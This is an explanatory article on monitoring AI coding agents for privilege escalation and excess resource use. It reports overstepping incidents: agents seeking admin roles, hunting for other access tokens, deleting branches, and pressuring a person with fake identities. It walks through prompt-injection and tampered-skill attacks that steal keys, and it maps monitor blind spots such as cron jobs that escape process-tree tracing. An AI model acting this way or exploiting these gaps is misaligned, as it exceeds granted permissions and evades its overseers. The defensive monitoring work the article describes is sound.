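# Monitoring AI agents for privilege escalation and abnormal resource use

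## What agent monitoring looks for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run shell commands and write and execute their own programs, usually on a developer's machine and with the developer's permissions. Monitoring such an agent means recording what it and its programs do, and raising an alert when the records suggest privilege escalation or abnormal resource use. Privilege escalation occurs when the agent gains permissions beyond those granted for its task. Abnormal resource use occurs when the agent consumes computing time, memory, network capacity, money or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in amounts that the task does not explain.

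### From proposed command to result

When a developer asks a coding agent to find the invented references in a bibliography, the model cannot look them up by itself. OpenAI notes that a model on its own can only propose shell commands, which the software around it, the harness, has to run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness first sends the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

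The permissions that apply to a command change between its proposal and its execution. A proposed command is only text and has no permissions. The harness then applies rules set by the user or an employer to decide whether to run it. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code makes this decision before the command runs, based on the command's wording and, in one mode, a second model's judgement of its safety. Once the command starts, it is an ordinary process under the developer's account, and the operating system lets it do whatever that account may do. If there is a sandbox, the operating system restricts the command, and every program it starts, to a set of permitted files and network hosts. Those limits can still be wide. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the working directory but read nearly the whole computer, including the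 files that hold cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. Bolin writes that the one in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

The output then returns to the model as text, and the harness records the call and its result in the trajectory, its log of the run. That log can contain very little detail. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded a coding agent's system calls (its programs' requests to the operating system) while it worked on the bibliography task. In one run, the trajectory held a single action, a few lines of generated code, while the system calls showed 35 connections to the publication registry Crossref to look up seven titles. They also constructed a hostile version of the task, in which a helper script uploads the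 user's private login keys and then performs the expected check. The trajectory shows only one command that finished successfully. What a monitor can catch therefore depends first on its sensors, which range from the harness's own log to probes in the operating system and the logs of cloud providers.

### Three levels of privilege

On a single machine, privilege escalation has long meant that a user with few rights exploits a flaw to reach another user's resources or to gain root, the account with full control (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*). For an agent, the simplest case is a program it writes that starts under the developer's account and ends up running as root.

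Cloud accounts and machine clusters attach permissions to identities and roles. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case from the company's internal use in which the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the action. This kind of escalation needs no software flaw, because an identity that is allowed to grant roles can grant one with more permissions than the task requires.

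Applications have their own permissions. Ji and colleagues describe a smart-home agent that lets guests leave messages and lets the owner open the front door. If a guest's message leads the agent to open the door, the guest has gained the owner's permission, but the operating system detects no violation because the program is allowed to make that call.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define privilege escalation. Ji and colleagues define T<sub>q</sub> as the smallest set of actions that a request q requires, and count every action outside it as escalation. This definition is clear, but nobody knows T<sub>q</sub> in advance, as they acknowledge, and taken literally it counts an unnecessary read of a harmless file as escalation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, "semantic" escalation, in which each call in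 a sequence is authorised but the calls' combined effect exceeds what the user meant to authorise. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send e-mail can e-mail the records to a stranger, and a check on each call alone would allow both calls.

### Attempts and successes

The billing role was only an attempt, and a monitor should record it separately from successes, because a tally that combines the two is close to useless. A blocked attempt is evidence of how the agent behaved and of a control that worked. After a successful one, investigators also need to find out what the agent reached. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" by AI agents on the website of Canada's national library and archives, where the government found no sign of compromise. The same summer, OpenAI's agents executed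 code on 41 production machines of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

Blocking also limits the evidence, because when a sandbox stops the first step of an attack, the steps that depend on it never happen and the records cannot show where they would have led. For this reason, Bühler and colleagues let attacks run to the end inside a disposable virtual machine. A single denial may mean very little, since a build tool that needs an unlisted host will produce one. Repeated denials are more informative. Anthropic writes that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

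### Why an agent consumes too much

Abnormal resource use has no fixed threshold, since an hour of computation is reasonable for compiling a large program but far too much for correcting a spelling mistake. It shares at least three distinct causes with privilege escalation.

Monitoring looks for ordinary faults, such as an agent stuck in a loop. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that called a search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error, and kept repeating the same call. Such loops can use many tokens because a harness such as Codex sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, a hundred calls send about five million. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged part of the prompt.

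Another cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project whose documentation pointed to a web page with hidden text. The agent followed the text and sent an outside server a system file that listed user accounts. The same method could also make an agent run a heavy computation for someone else's benefit.

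The agent may also do something that neither its user nor an outsider requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, and from a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. The company wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has since attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to misaligned behaviour, though according to the same report the agents were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks.

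Some research does not consider what agents choose to do on their own. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate privileges only when an adversary prompts them, so although their defence stopped every attack in their tests, that result does not apply to the billing case or the token search. Yet agents also do unrequested things during ordinary work. Two of the *AgentSpy* researchers inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them, they found activity unrelated to the task, most often network access that nobody had asked for.

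Retry loops, prompt injections and an agent's own overreach produce much the same graph of processor time or spending, but they need different remedies. For a retry loop, the defender can repair the tool or cap the number of retries. For an injection, the defender needs to find the poisoned source and whoever else has read it. If the agent itself is overreaching, the defender can narrow its permissions. To tell these causes apart, the defender needs the user's request and the tool outputs as well as the resource figures.

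### Rules and baselines

A rule-based detector compares each event with a list of forbidden ones. The rules in *AgentSpy* cover reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unlisted hosts. A single matching system call triggers an alert that names the rule and the process. The method needs no data from earlier runs, but it catches only what whoever wrote the rules foresaw. In the *AgentSpy* test, every missed attack was of one kind, in which a script added a hostile address to the settings of Git, the version-control program. The script did this inside the permitted workspace and produced no network traffic.

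Anomaly detection starts from a baseline, the measured range of behaviour for ordinary runs of a kind of task, and raises an alert when a run falls too far outside it. That requires a measure of distance. Bühler and colleagues built one to check how consistently an agent works, not to raise alarms, but it illustrates the principle. For commands, files and hosts separately, they convert the counts in each run to proportions and compute, for runs a and b,

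similarity = Σ<sub>r</sub> min(p<sub>a</sub>(r), p<sub>b</sub>(r)) / Σ<sub>r</sub> max(p<sub>a</sub>(r), p<sub>b</sub>(r)),

where p<sub>a</sub>(r) is the share of resource r in run a. Identical proportions give 1, and runs with nothing in common give 0. The choice of proportions has a price. A run that contacts the same hosts in the same mix, but a thousand times as often, also scores 1. Such a measure can reveal an odd choice of programs and is blind to sheer excess, for which a monitor needs absolute amounts.

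Baselines suit ordinary services better than agents. A web server runs the same code for every request, so the programs it starts and the hosts it contacts vary little. An agent writes part of its code during the task, so the same request can produce different programs on each run. Zheng and colleagues note that a filter restricted to Git commands fails when the agent does the same job with other tools. In three runs of the bibliography task by one model, two never used the download program curl and the third ran it 32 times, partly for web searches. All three passed the tests. The *AgentSpy* reviewers flagged those searches as unrequested, although a developer might well have considered them part of doing the task carefully. Rules and baselines can't determine whether such actions fit the request, so Zheng and colleagues, and Anthropic in auto mode, have a second model judge that.

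### Counting a monitor's errors

Bühler and colleagues tested their rules on 50 runs. In half of the runs, the agent's guidance files contained a planted instruction to run a malicious script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent carried out the attack | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Agent did not | 0 | 32 | 32 |

A missed detection is a real event that raises no alert. Here the monitor missed 4 of 18, or 22%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that raise an alert, here 0 of 32. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, here 14 of 14. Both perfect scores are based on few runs. A monitor with an underlying false alarm rate of 9% would still raise no alerts in 32 harmless runs about one time in twenty.

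Precision also depends on how common real problems are, and few workplaces see an attack in a third of their runs. Anthropic reports that its classifier for auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. If those rates held everywhere, 68% of blocks would be correct when one action in 100 is dangerous, but only 2% would be correct when one in 10,000 is. An error rate of 0.4% per action also gives a harmless run of 200 actions a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

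Some tests measure missed detections but not false alarms. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command, and 910 of them (86%) approved it, while the classifier missed 116 of the same commands (11%). The comparison included no harmless commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier.

Detection delay is the time between an event and the alert. A rule can fire on the first forbidden call, but a comparison of whole runs has to wait until the run ends. In practice the delay can be far longer. The research group Transluce reported the May 28 and June 9 attempts on the Canadian site to the government on September 28. Events can go undetected even when a company has the records. Zack Korman, head of the security firm Embroidery, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI "had all the logs" and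 still failed to catch its agents.

### Production, training and evaluation

Much of the public evidence on agents that overstep their permissions comes from training and evaluation rather than production, where an agent works on real tasks for a user. In training, a developer has a model practise tasks to change its behaviour. In an evaluation, the developer or an outside tester measures what the model does. Tom's Guide reports that the incidents OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged took place during research or security evaluations. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a review of agents' internet access "during training and evaluation".

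Test settings can invite the behaviour that monitoring looks for. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it on a task to break into a simulated network. An agent that reconciles invoices has no such assignment, so the case shows that a model can do this but not how often a deployed agent would. Large totals do not help much either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure counts cases under investigation, and no rate can be calculated from it without the number of runs.

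Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer and less dramatic. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and one that tried to change a production database. Experts who spoke to ITPro think agents inside other companies may be overstepping their limits unnoticed, which is plausible, but they don't estimate how many.

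## Recording what an agent and its programs do

A monitor can draw on six kinds of record: the trajectory, captured traffic between the harness and the model, system calls, network records, identity and cloud provider logs, and usage or cost meters. Records made near the model, such as the trajectory, contain the reasons for an action but few of its effects. The effects appear in records made near the machine, such as system calls, which don't include the reasons. An investigator therefore usually needs at least two kinds of record and a reliable way to match their entries.

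### The trajectory

An entry in a trajectory typically contains the model's written reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output. Some harnesses also export their logs in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. This format records each step as a span, which has a start time, an end time and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for one request to a model, which returns an answer or a tool call request. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, Claude Code can produce such spans and fills in the conversation identifier, model and tool name.

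The conventions are still in development, and software built around them is not always compatible. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, an issue in the code repository of the web-publishing system Drupal, describes model calls that are linked only by undocumented text prefixes. After one change introduced a new prefix, no existing viewer could read it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats the lack of a common format as a central open problem, because few formats cover all of reasoning, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems.

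The harness writes the trajectory, so a faulty or compromised harness can write a false one. If the harness stores the log where its user account can write, other programs running under that account can also edit it afterwards. Immediately sending each entry to another machine reduces that risk. Even if nothing alters the trajectory, the reasoning is only the model's own account, and the output is only what the tool printed. Some providers return the reasoning encrypted, as Bühler and colleagues point out, which leaves a list of actions with no stated reasons. The log also omits whatever a script does after it starts, unless the script prints it.

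### Traffic between harness and model

A sensor can take its own copy of the conversation with the model. The harness encrypts its requests before they leave the machine, so a network sensor cannot read them. But the harness first passes the plain text to an encryption library, and Zheng and colleagues attach probes to the library functions that send and receive. The probes use eBPF, which lets Linux run small programs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden* that the kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or misuse memory.

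One record holds a fragment of a request or response, along with the process and the time. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) caps each fragment at about 128 kilobytes and flags the ones that lost bytes. Its probe recognises prompts and responses by keywords near the start of OpenAI's and Anthropic's messages, so a provider with a different format would probably need new keywords.

This copy includes the model's request for a tool call even if the harness omits the call from the trajectory, because the request still arrives through the encryption library. A harness that uses a different library needs probes in a different place, and anyone who controls the kernel or the collecting program can tamper with the copy. Like the trajectory, the copy records tool calls but not what the programs they start do. It also captures source code, personal data and any passwords in prompts, so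 it needs tighter protection than most logs.

### System calls

A program can do little outside its own memory without making a system call to the operating system, so these calls are the fullest record of what generated code does to a machine. Linux's built-in audit subsystem records each selected call, along with the process, the file or address concerned, the result and the time. Bühler and colleagues use it with a filter for the agent's account and process tree. For their security rules they use Falco, an open-source threat detector that can collect the same kind of event through eBPF. An eBPF sensor can discard unwanted events inside the kernel, which saves the time of copying them out.

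Designers leave some gaps deliberately to keep the records manageable. AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls that act on a file already open, so its log shows that a program opened a file but not how much it read. Agent-Warden records only operations that succeeded, to avoid drawing links from those that never took effect. That is sensible for tracing data, but it omits refused attempts, which are also evidence when monitoring for privilege escalation. Cui and colleagues also list kinds of access that their sensor misses altogether, such as access through memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were part of its own memory, and through io_uring, a Linux interface for submitting file and network operations in batches.

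An ordinary program cannot edit these entries once a protected collector has them. A program with root may be able to, and Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the software that loads the sensor remain trustworthy. You also cannot tell from system calls why a program is doing something, and you can tell very little about its computation, because a program can keep a processor busy for an hour while making hardly any system calls.

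### A tampered skill, record by record

Many coding agents can load skills, which are folders of instructions and helper scripts for a kind of task. The bibliography task in *AgentSpy* comes with a citation-management skill that has six scripts, including one that validates references. In the key-stealing version, Bühler and colleagues added an instruction for the agent to run another script before reporting, supposedly to refresh a cache of publication data.

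| Event | Trajectory | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the script | One tool call with exit status 0 | A shell starts the script |
| The script reads a key | No entry | The transfer program curl opens a private key |
| The script sends the key out | No entry | curl connects to an outside host on port 443 |

An exit status of 0 usually means success. Here it comes from the skill's genuine validation script, which the malicious script starts as its last step. The trajectory is therefore accurate but gives an analyst no reason to investigate. The system calls, however, break two of AgentSpy's rules, one on credentials and one on unlisted hosts. Each alert names a process, which lets an analyst trace curl back to the malicious script and the script back to the agent's tool call.

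Even so, the log does not prove theft. It does not contain the bytes that curl sent, so the analyst has to infer the upload from the order of two calls by one process. The log also doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. It shows that the agent opened the skill's instructions, but not the sentence that had been added to them. That sentence is in the trajectory or the captured traffic, because the model had to read it before acting on it. An investigator who had only the system calls might conclude that the agent had decided to steal a key, while the command would look routine to someone who had only the trajectory.

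### Network records

A network sensor typically writes one entry per connection, with the addresses and ports at both ends, the time, the duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Bühler and colleagues run the traffic logger Zeek alongside the audit subsystem, mainly so that they can translate the numerical addresses in system calls into host names. If the sensor runs on a router or on the host of a virtual machine, the agent's programs cannot edit its entries.

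The entries omit the process that opened the connection, the content of encrypted traffic, and any activity that stays on the machine. In *AgentSpy*, the agent using one of the models contacted no host except the model's provider in 46 of 77 tasks.

Knowing where an agent sent data can be informative even without knowing what it sent. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it without authorisation to a public paste service, a site for sharing text. A network record could have shown the upload but not the reason for it, which was that the agent's browser tool needed a web address to cite.

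### Cloud logs and usage meters

Permissions in a cloud account can change without any unusual system call on the agent's machine, because the change happens at the provider. Two logs cover these changes. The identity provider's log records sign-ins and issued access tokens, usually with the identity, time, source address and method. The control-plane log records requests to create, change or grant access to resources, normally with the identity, action, resource, time and whether the provider allowed the request. Programs on the agent's machine cannot edit these logs, but an identity with enough administrative rights may be able to turn logging off or delete stored copies.

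Control-plane logs omit what happens on the agent's machine and any requests that never reach the provider. For example, Claude Code's automated check blocked the administrator role, so that attempt would appear in the harness's records but not in the cloud account's. Many services also log individual reads of stored data only if the customer turns that on. For permissions inside an application, such as the right to open the smart-home door, the useful record is the application's own log of who asked for what.

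Meters show how much of a resource was used, but not what it was used for. Linux can place processes in control groups and count the processor time and memory that each group uses. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists control groups among the building blocks of containers. For model use, the software vendor OpenObserve describes two standard OpenTelemetry measurements, one for tokens and one for the duration of each operation. Both are histograms, which sort many operations into size ranges. A histogram can show that large or slow requests have become more common, but it cannot identify the run responsible unless the harness attaches a label. A cloud bill is even less detailed, since it usually totals consumption by account and service, and it often lags behind the spending. The provider keeps the bill and its own token counts out of the agent's reach, but a token count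 from the harness is only as reliable as the harness.

### Matching entries from different records

The most direct way to join records is to follow the tree of parent and child processes. When one program starts another, the kernel can report both process IDs, so a sensor can trace a curl process back through the script that started it to the agent's harness. Zheng and colleagues build this tree as events occur and keep only events from the agent and its descendants.

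The process tree can be wrong or incomplete. Linux reuses process numbers, so a number recorded without a start time may later refer to an unrelated program. If a parent exits before its child, Linux assigns the child to another process, such as the service manager systemd, and a sensor that looks up the parent too late finds the wrong one. An agent can also get a program that was already running to do work for it. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the Linux service that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. The script descends from cron rather than from the agent, so a filter limited to the agent's tree never records the connection.

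A monitor can also use timing to link actions to a model's responses. AgentSight links an action to a response if the action follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. This needs no shared identifier, but it cannot connect a response to a job that runs an hour later. On a busy machine, it also matches some actions to the wrong response, because two agents can receive responses within the same half second. A wider window catches more delayed actions but also produces more false matches.

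AgentSight also compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of later system calls. A match on a rare file name is good evidence, but a common name may match by chance. The comparison can also miss links, because generated code can assemble names that the response never contained. In the tampered skill, the agent's command names the script but not the key or the outside host. Many websites can share one IP address, which makes address matches less reliable.

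Of these signals, the process tree records an actual step from cause to effect, but closeness in time and matching names are only clues. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the signals together establish causes "definitively". In the cron case, the process tree and the time window both fail. The script's name might have served as a clue, but AgentSight's filter has already excluded the events that contain it.

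### Labels that travel with files and processes

Bao and colleagues link events to prompts as the events happen, rather than reconstructing the link later. When their probe recognises a new prompt, the kernel assigns a number to the thread that sent it, and each later event caused by that thread carries the number. Child processes inherit it, as do files that a labelled process writes and any process that later opens or executes those files. Network connections pass it on in a similar way. In the cron attack, the scheduled job inherits the number from the files the agent wrote, so an analyst can trace the outside connection to the conversation that produced the script, however long the delay.

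Agent-Warden uses a plain mark that means only "connected with the agent". Let τ be 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for any other. For a single event, the rule that Cui and colleagues state in matrix form comes down to

τ<sub>target</sub> ← τ<sub>target</sub> ∨ τ<sub>source</sub>,

where ∨ means "or". If a process writes to a file, the process is the source and the file is the target. If it reads the file, the roles are reversed. A new process takes its parent's mark, and when a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues accept that last exaggeration so that a short-lived helper process cannot break the chain.

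The rule can change a mark from 0 to 1 but never back, so marks accumulate. If an agent adds a line to a shared log and a backup service reads that log, the service is marked, and so is every file it writes afterwards, including copies of files the agent never touched. Bao and colleagues call this dependency explosion. They limit it by giving each independent prompt a new number and by blocking transfers between sessions or from an older label to a newer one. A blocked transfer still leaves an entry that points to the other chain. If one session writes a malicious instruction into a project's guidance file and a later session follows it, the two chains stay separate, but an analyst can find one from the other.

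Labels work well for delayed effects and for programs outside the agent's process tree, the two places where AgentSight's joins are weakest. Their accuracy is unknown, because Bao and colleagues demonstrated their system on two cases and have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. Agent-Warden's file marks exist only in memory, so a reboot erases them and a memory shortage can too. A label also shows only contact, since a program that opened a labelled file may have ignored its contents.

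### Where the sensor must sit

Some sandboxes complicate recording because they run the agent's code on a different kernel from the one the sensor is attached to. Processes in an ordinary container, however, run on the host's kernel, as the Kata Containers documentation explains, so a system-call sensor on the host can record them. Each container numbers its processes separately, so each log entry needs a container identifier to distinguish process 12 in one container from process 12 in another.

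gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host, and this kernel runs as an ordinary program. The security guide from gVisor gives a small example. When a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, gVisor answers from a table of its own and the host kernel receives no call. The program doesn't appear in the host's process list either. Other requests do lead to calls on the host, but these do not correspond one to one with the originals. A sensor on the host therefore records gVisor at work and not the agent's programs. Hiroki Suezawa, a security engineer at the company Mercari, says in Sysdig's *falco extends to gvisor* that this had prevented his team from monitoring gVisor with Falco, until the two projects connected their software.

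A monitor can record what sandboxed code does by collecting events from gVisor's kernel. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes trace points for every system call, and the sandbox streams the resulting events to a separate monitoring process that the sandboxed code cannot reach. The events can include full file paths and the container's identifier (gVisor, 2022). The stream is asynchronous, according to a gVisor developer guide, so an action may finish before the monitor receives the event.

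A small virtual machine runs its own complete kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs one host process for each machine, and Agache and colleagues note that the host's ordinary process list shows every machine. The list does not show what runs inside a machine, so an agent that compiles a program, opens a key and uploads it looks from the host like a single busy process. The same is true of Kata Containers, which starts each container inside a virtual machine. The documentation of Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that offers Kata as an option, states that the host and guest do not share a kernel when Kata is used.

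For virtual machines, the system-call sensor has to run in the guest. AgentSpy records inside a Firecracker virtual machine and copies the logs out when the run is over. Until then, the logs are on the same machine as the code they describe. The network sensor and the processor meter can stay on the host, where code in the guest cannot edit their records, but they treat the whole machine as one unit. AgentSpy starts recording only after it has installed the task's software. This keeps setup out of the agent's record, but a malicious package could act during installation without being recorded.

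The harness can also run outside the virtual machine and send only its commands inside. The model's traffic and the system calls then come from two kernels with separate process trees and clocks, and a clock error of half a second is enough to stop AgentSight from matching them by its time window. A safer design passes an identifier for the run into the virtual machine with every command.

### Fields for attributing an event

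To attribute an event to an agent and to the person it was working for, the joined records need at least seven fields:

- the agent, meaning the harness and model with their versions;
- the run, as one identifier that every sensor and sandbox shares, for which OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier can serve;
- the task, as the text of the request or a reference to it, since nobody can otherwise judge whether an action exceeded it;
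- the human requester, or the owner of the schedule that started the run;
- the credential, meaning the account, role or token that authorised the action, identified without storing the secret itself;
- the process, as its number, its start time and its machine or container;
- the time, from synchronised clocks.

The requester and the credential are the easiest details to lose. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a commentary on the OpenTelemetry conventions, notes that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or within what limits. If an agent uses a developer's cloud credentials, the control-plane log records both the agent's and the developer's actions under the developer's name. A separate, short-lived credential for each run avoids that confusion and links the cloud log directly to the trajectory.

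Some of these links don't have to be reconstructed if the software that runs the agent records them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for such software, connects each model call to the associated tool call, decision, person, resource and audit entry, and lists any required evidence that is missing. It covers only operations that pass through its runtime, so monitoring activity elsewhere on the machine still requires sensors from the table below.

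| Record | One entry contains | Who could alter it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Reasoning, tool call, output | The harness; programs that can write to the log file | Actions inside a script; reasoning that the provider encrypts |
| Harness–model traffic | Plain text of part of a request or response, process, time | Anyone who controls the kernel or collector | Effects of tool calls; messages the probe fails to recognise |
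| System calls | Process, call, file or address, result, time | Root, or anyone who controls the kernel or collector | Purpose, most calculation, calls outside the filter |
| Network | Addresses, ports, time, bytes | Whoever controls the network sensor | Process, encrypted content, local activity |
| Identity and control plane | Identity, action, resource, time, outcome | The provider; administrators of the account | Local activity, blocked commands, often reads of stored data |
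| Usage and billing | Amount used by a process group, request or account over a period | Whoever runs the meter: the host, harness or provider | Purpose, and often the run responsible |

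## Signals of privilege escalation

Almost every sign of privilege escalation also appears in ordinary work. Installing a package can involve root rights, new files in system directories and programs that run from a temporary folder. A developer who is debugging may enter a running container or open a configuration file containing passwords. For each event, a monitor therefore needs information about which harmless activity it resembles and what other evidence would distinguish the two.

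### On a single machine

The most direct signal of privilege escalation on Linux is a process that acquires a user identity or capability that the agent's account lacked. Linux gives every process a user identity, which it checks when the process opens a file, and divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as the right to load kernel modules, which a process can hold separately. Falco's *Default Rules* includes a rule for processes that change their user with the system call setuid. It exempts sudo, the usual tool for running a command as root, and processes that are already root, because these are usually giving up rights. The maintainers still expect false alarms, since many applications change user legitimately. The exemption for sudo makes less sense for an agent, which can call sudo itself if the developer's account needs no password for it. A monitor for agents should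 record those calls and look for a matching approval in the harness's log.

Changes to configuration files take effect when a program next reads them. A line in sudo's settings can let an account run commands as root from its next use of sudo, and a line in a shell's startup file can run extra code whenever someone opens a terminal. An agent's harness also has permission settings. The default rules in Anthropic's auto mode block changes to them, along with installing login keys or scheduled jobs and turning off logging. Falco has a rule for shell startup files, but it ignores writes by shells because these are so common, and the maintainers warn that it may therefore miss real changes. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which do most of their work through a shell. A defender can change the rule to include writes by shells and limit it to the agent's process tree, which should remove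 much of the noise.

Few programs have a reason to read a private key, so Falco flags any program outside the SSH family that reads from the directory where SSH keeps its login keys. Running a program from a temporary directory is much weaker evidence, because installers routinely unpack and run scripts there. Checking where a package came from helps distinguish ordinary installations from suspicious ones. Auto mode's block rules make an exception for packages already declared in the project's manifest, its list of dependencies. This reduces false alarms, but a declared package can still be malicious.

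A process escaping a container has to get past namespaces, the kernel structures that determine which processes, files and network interfaces it can reach. Container software uses the system call setns to join a container's namespaces, and an escaping process uses the same call to join the host's. Falco's rule for detecting setns calls therefore exempts a long list of programs, and the maintainers recommend adjusting the rule to each environment. The direction of the move is more informative than the call itself, because an engineer debugging a container enters it from the host, while an escaping process moves from the container to the host.

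| Signal | Sensor | Harmless lookalike | Separating fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process gains root's identity or a new capability | System calls | Installing a package with sudo | An approval in the trajectory for that command |
| A program changes privilege settings or a startup file | System calls, with a copy of the file | An installer adds its folder to the shell's search path | The added text: a path, or a command or permission |
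| A program reads a private key or token | System calls, network records | SSH fetches code; a backup program copies the home directory | The program's name, and whether it then contacts an unlisted host |
| A program runs from a temporary directory | System calls | A package manager builds a dependency | A package manager as ancestor, and a declared package |
| A process joins the host's namespaces | System calls on the host's kernel | An engineer debugs a container | Whether the process began inside the agent's container |

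A standard installation of Falco would miss most of these signals because it loads only the rules that its maintainers class as stable. The rules on setuid, namespaces, startup files, scheduled jobs and SSH directories are in the less mature "incubating" group. The stable rules do cover symbolic links placed over sensitive system files, and the launch of a file system debugger in a privileged container, which Falco lists as a possible way to escape the container.

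### AgentSpy's rules

Bühler and colleagues replace Falco's default rules with AgentSpy's own four classes, on credentials, files outside the workspace, untrusted programs or privilege gains, and untrusted hosts. The rules refer only to things the operating system knows about, such as the agent's account, its workspace, the usual locations of credentials and the calls that change privileges. The same rules can therefore apply to a bibliography and to a database migration. If a task needs something outside the boundary, the defender adds it to that task's allow list and leaves the rule alone. A rule of the credential class, with an allow list for deploying a website over SSH, could look like this:

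```
task "deploy website":
    allowed_reads = { (ssh, deploy_key) }

rule credential_read:
    for each system call c in the agent's process tree:
        if c tries to open a file for reading
           and c.file is in a standard credential location
           and c.file is not a public key
           and (c.program, c.file) is not in allowed_reads:
               alert(c.program, c.command_line,
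                     c.working_directory, c.file, c.result)
```

An allow list that pairs each file with a program is stricter than one that lists files alone. SSH can read the deployment key without an alert, but the rule still fires if a tampered script uses curl to read it. For most other tasks, the allow list would be empty. Recording the result of each call shows whether the attempt succeeded.

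Package installation needs an entry in the network class, usually the address of a package registry. The rule then allows any connection to that registry, including an upload. Debugging causes less trouble than one might expect, because exploring the environment breaks no rules unless the agent opens a credential. Agents explored their environment, for example the directories around their workspace, in five of the 88 combinations of task and model that Bühler and colleagues inspected. The design thus avoids many false alarms but does not detect an agent that is only surveying the machine.

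Each rule checks one call at a time, so none can describe a sequence such as "read a key, then contact a new host". For such a sequence, AgentSpy raises two alerts and the analyst has to connect them. A single call may also look harmless until much later. For example, the malicious Git address that AgentSpy missed becomes dangerous only when the agent sends code to it. Bühler and colleagues propose a custom rule for tasks that have no reason to add a Git address.

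### In clusters and cloud accounts

A privileged container has nearly all of the host's capabilities and can reach its devices, so whoever controls one is close to controlling the machine. Some legitimate system software needs that access. Falco therefore gives the start of a privileged container its lowest listed priority, "info", and exempts trusted images. The maintainers treat the event mainly as a reason to take other alerts from the same container more seriously.

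Most software in a cloud acts through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. One identity can also impersonate another by obtaining a short-lived token that lets it act with the other account's permissions. If account A may impersonate B, and B may impersonate C, then A can use C's permissions through B even though nobody granted A access to C. Companies set up such chains on purpose, for example to avoid storing long-lived keys in a release system. Google Cloud lists every account in a suspicious chain, with the original caller at the bottom, and advises investigators to contact the owners at both ends and check the accounts between them. A chain that has appeared in every release for months is unlikely to be an attack, at least if the caller is the same.

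A defender also has to decide what counts as unusual. Google Cloud treats administrative activity in its AI services as anomalous if it is new for an identity or has not occurred for some time. By that definition, a newly deployed agent is anomalous on its first day and a quarterly job may be anomalous every quarter. A deployment record or a schedule can explain these cases. An agent that has used an excessive role daily since its deployment soon looks normal, so only a review of the role itself will reveal the problem.

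Adding an administrator leaves a clearer record because it requires a change to an access policy. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a finding for agents that grant sensitive roles, for example by giving a user the role for administering stored secrets. The finding lists the agent's identity, the role and the recipient, so an investigator can compare the grant with the request. That comparison would have settled the billing case at Anthropic, where the user had asked only for read access.

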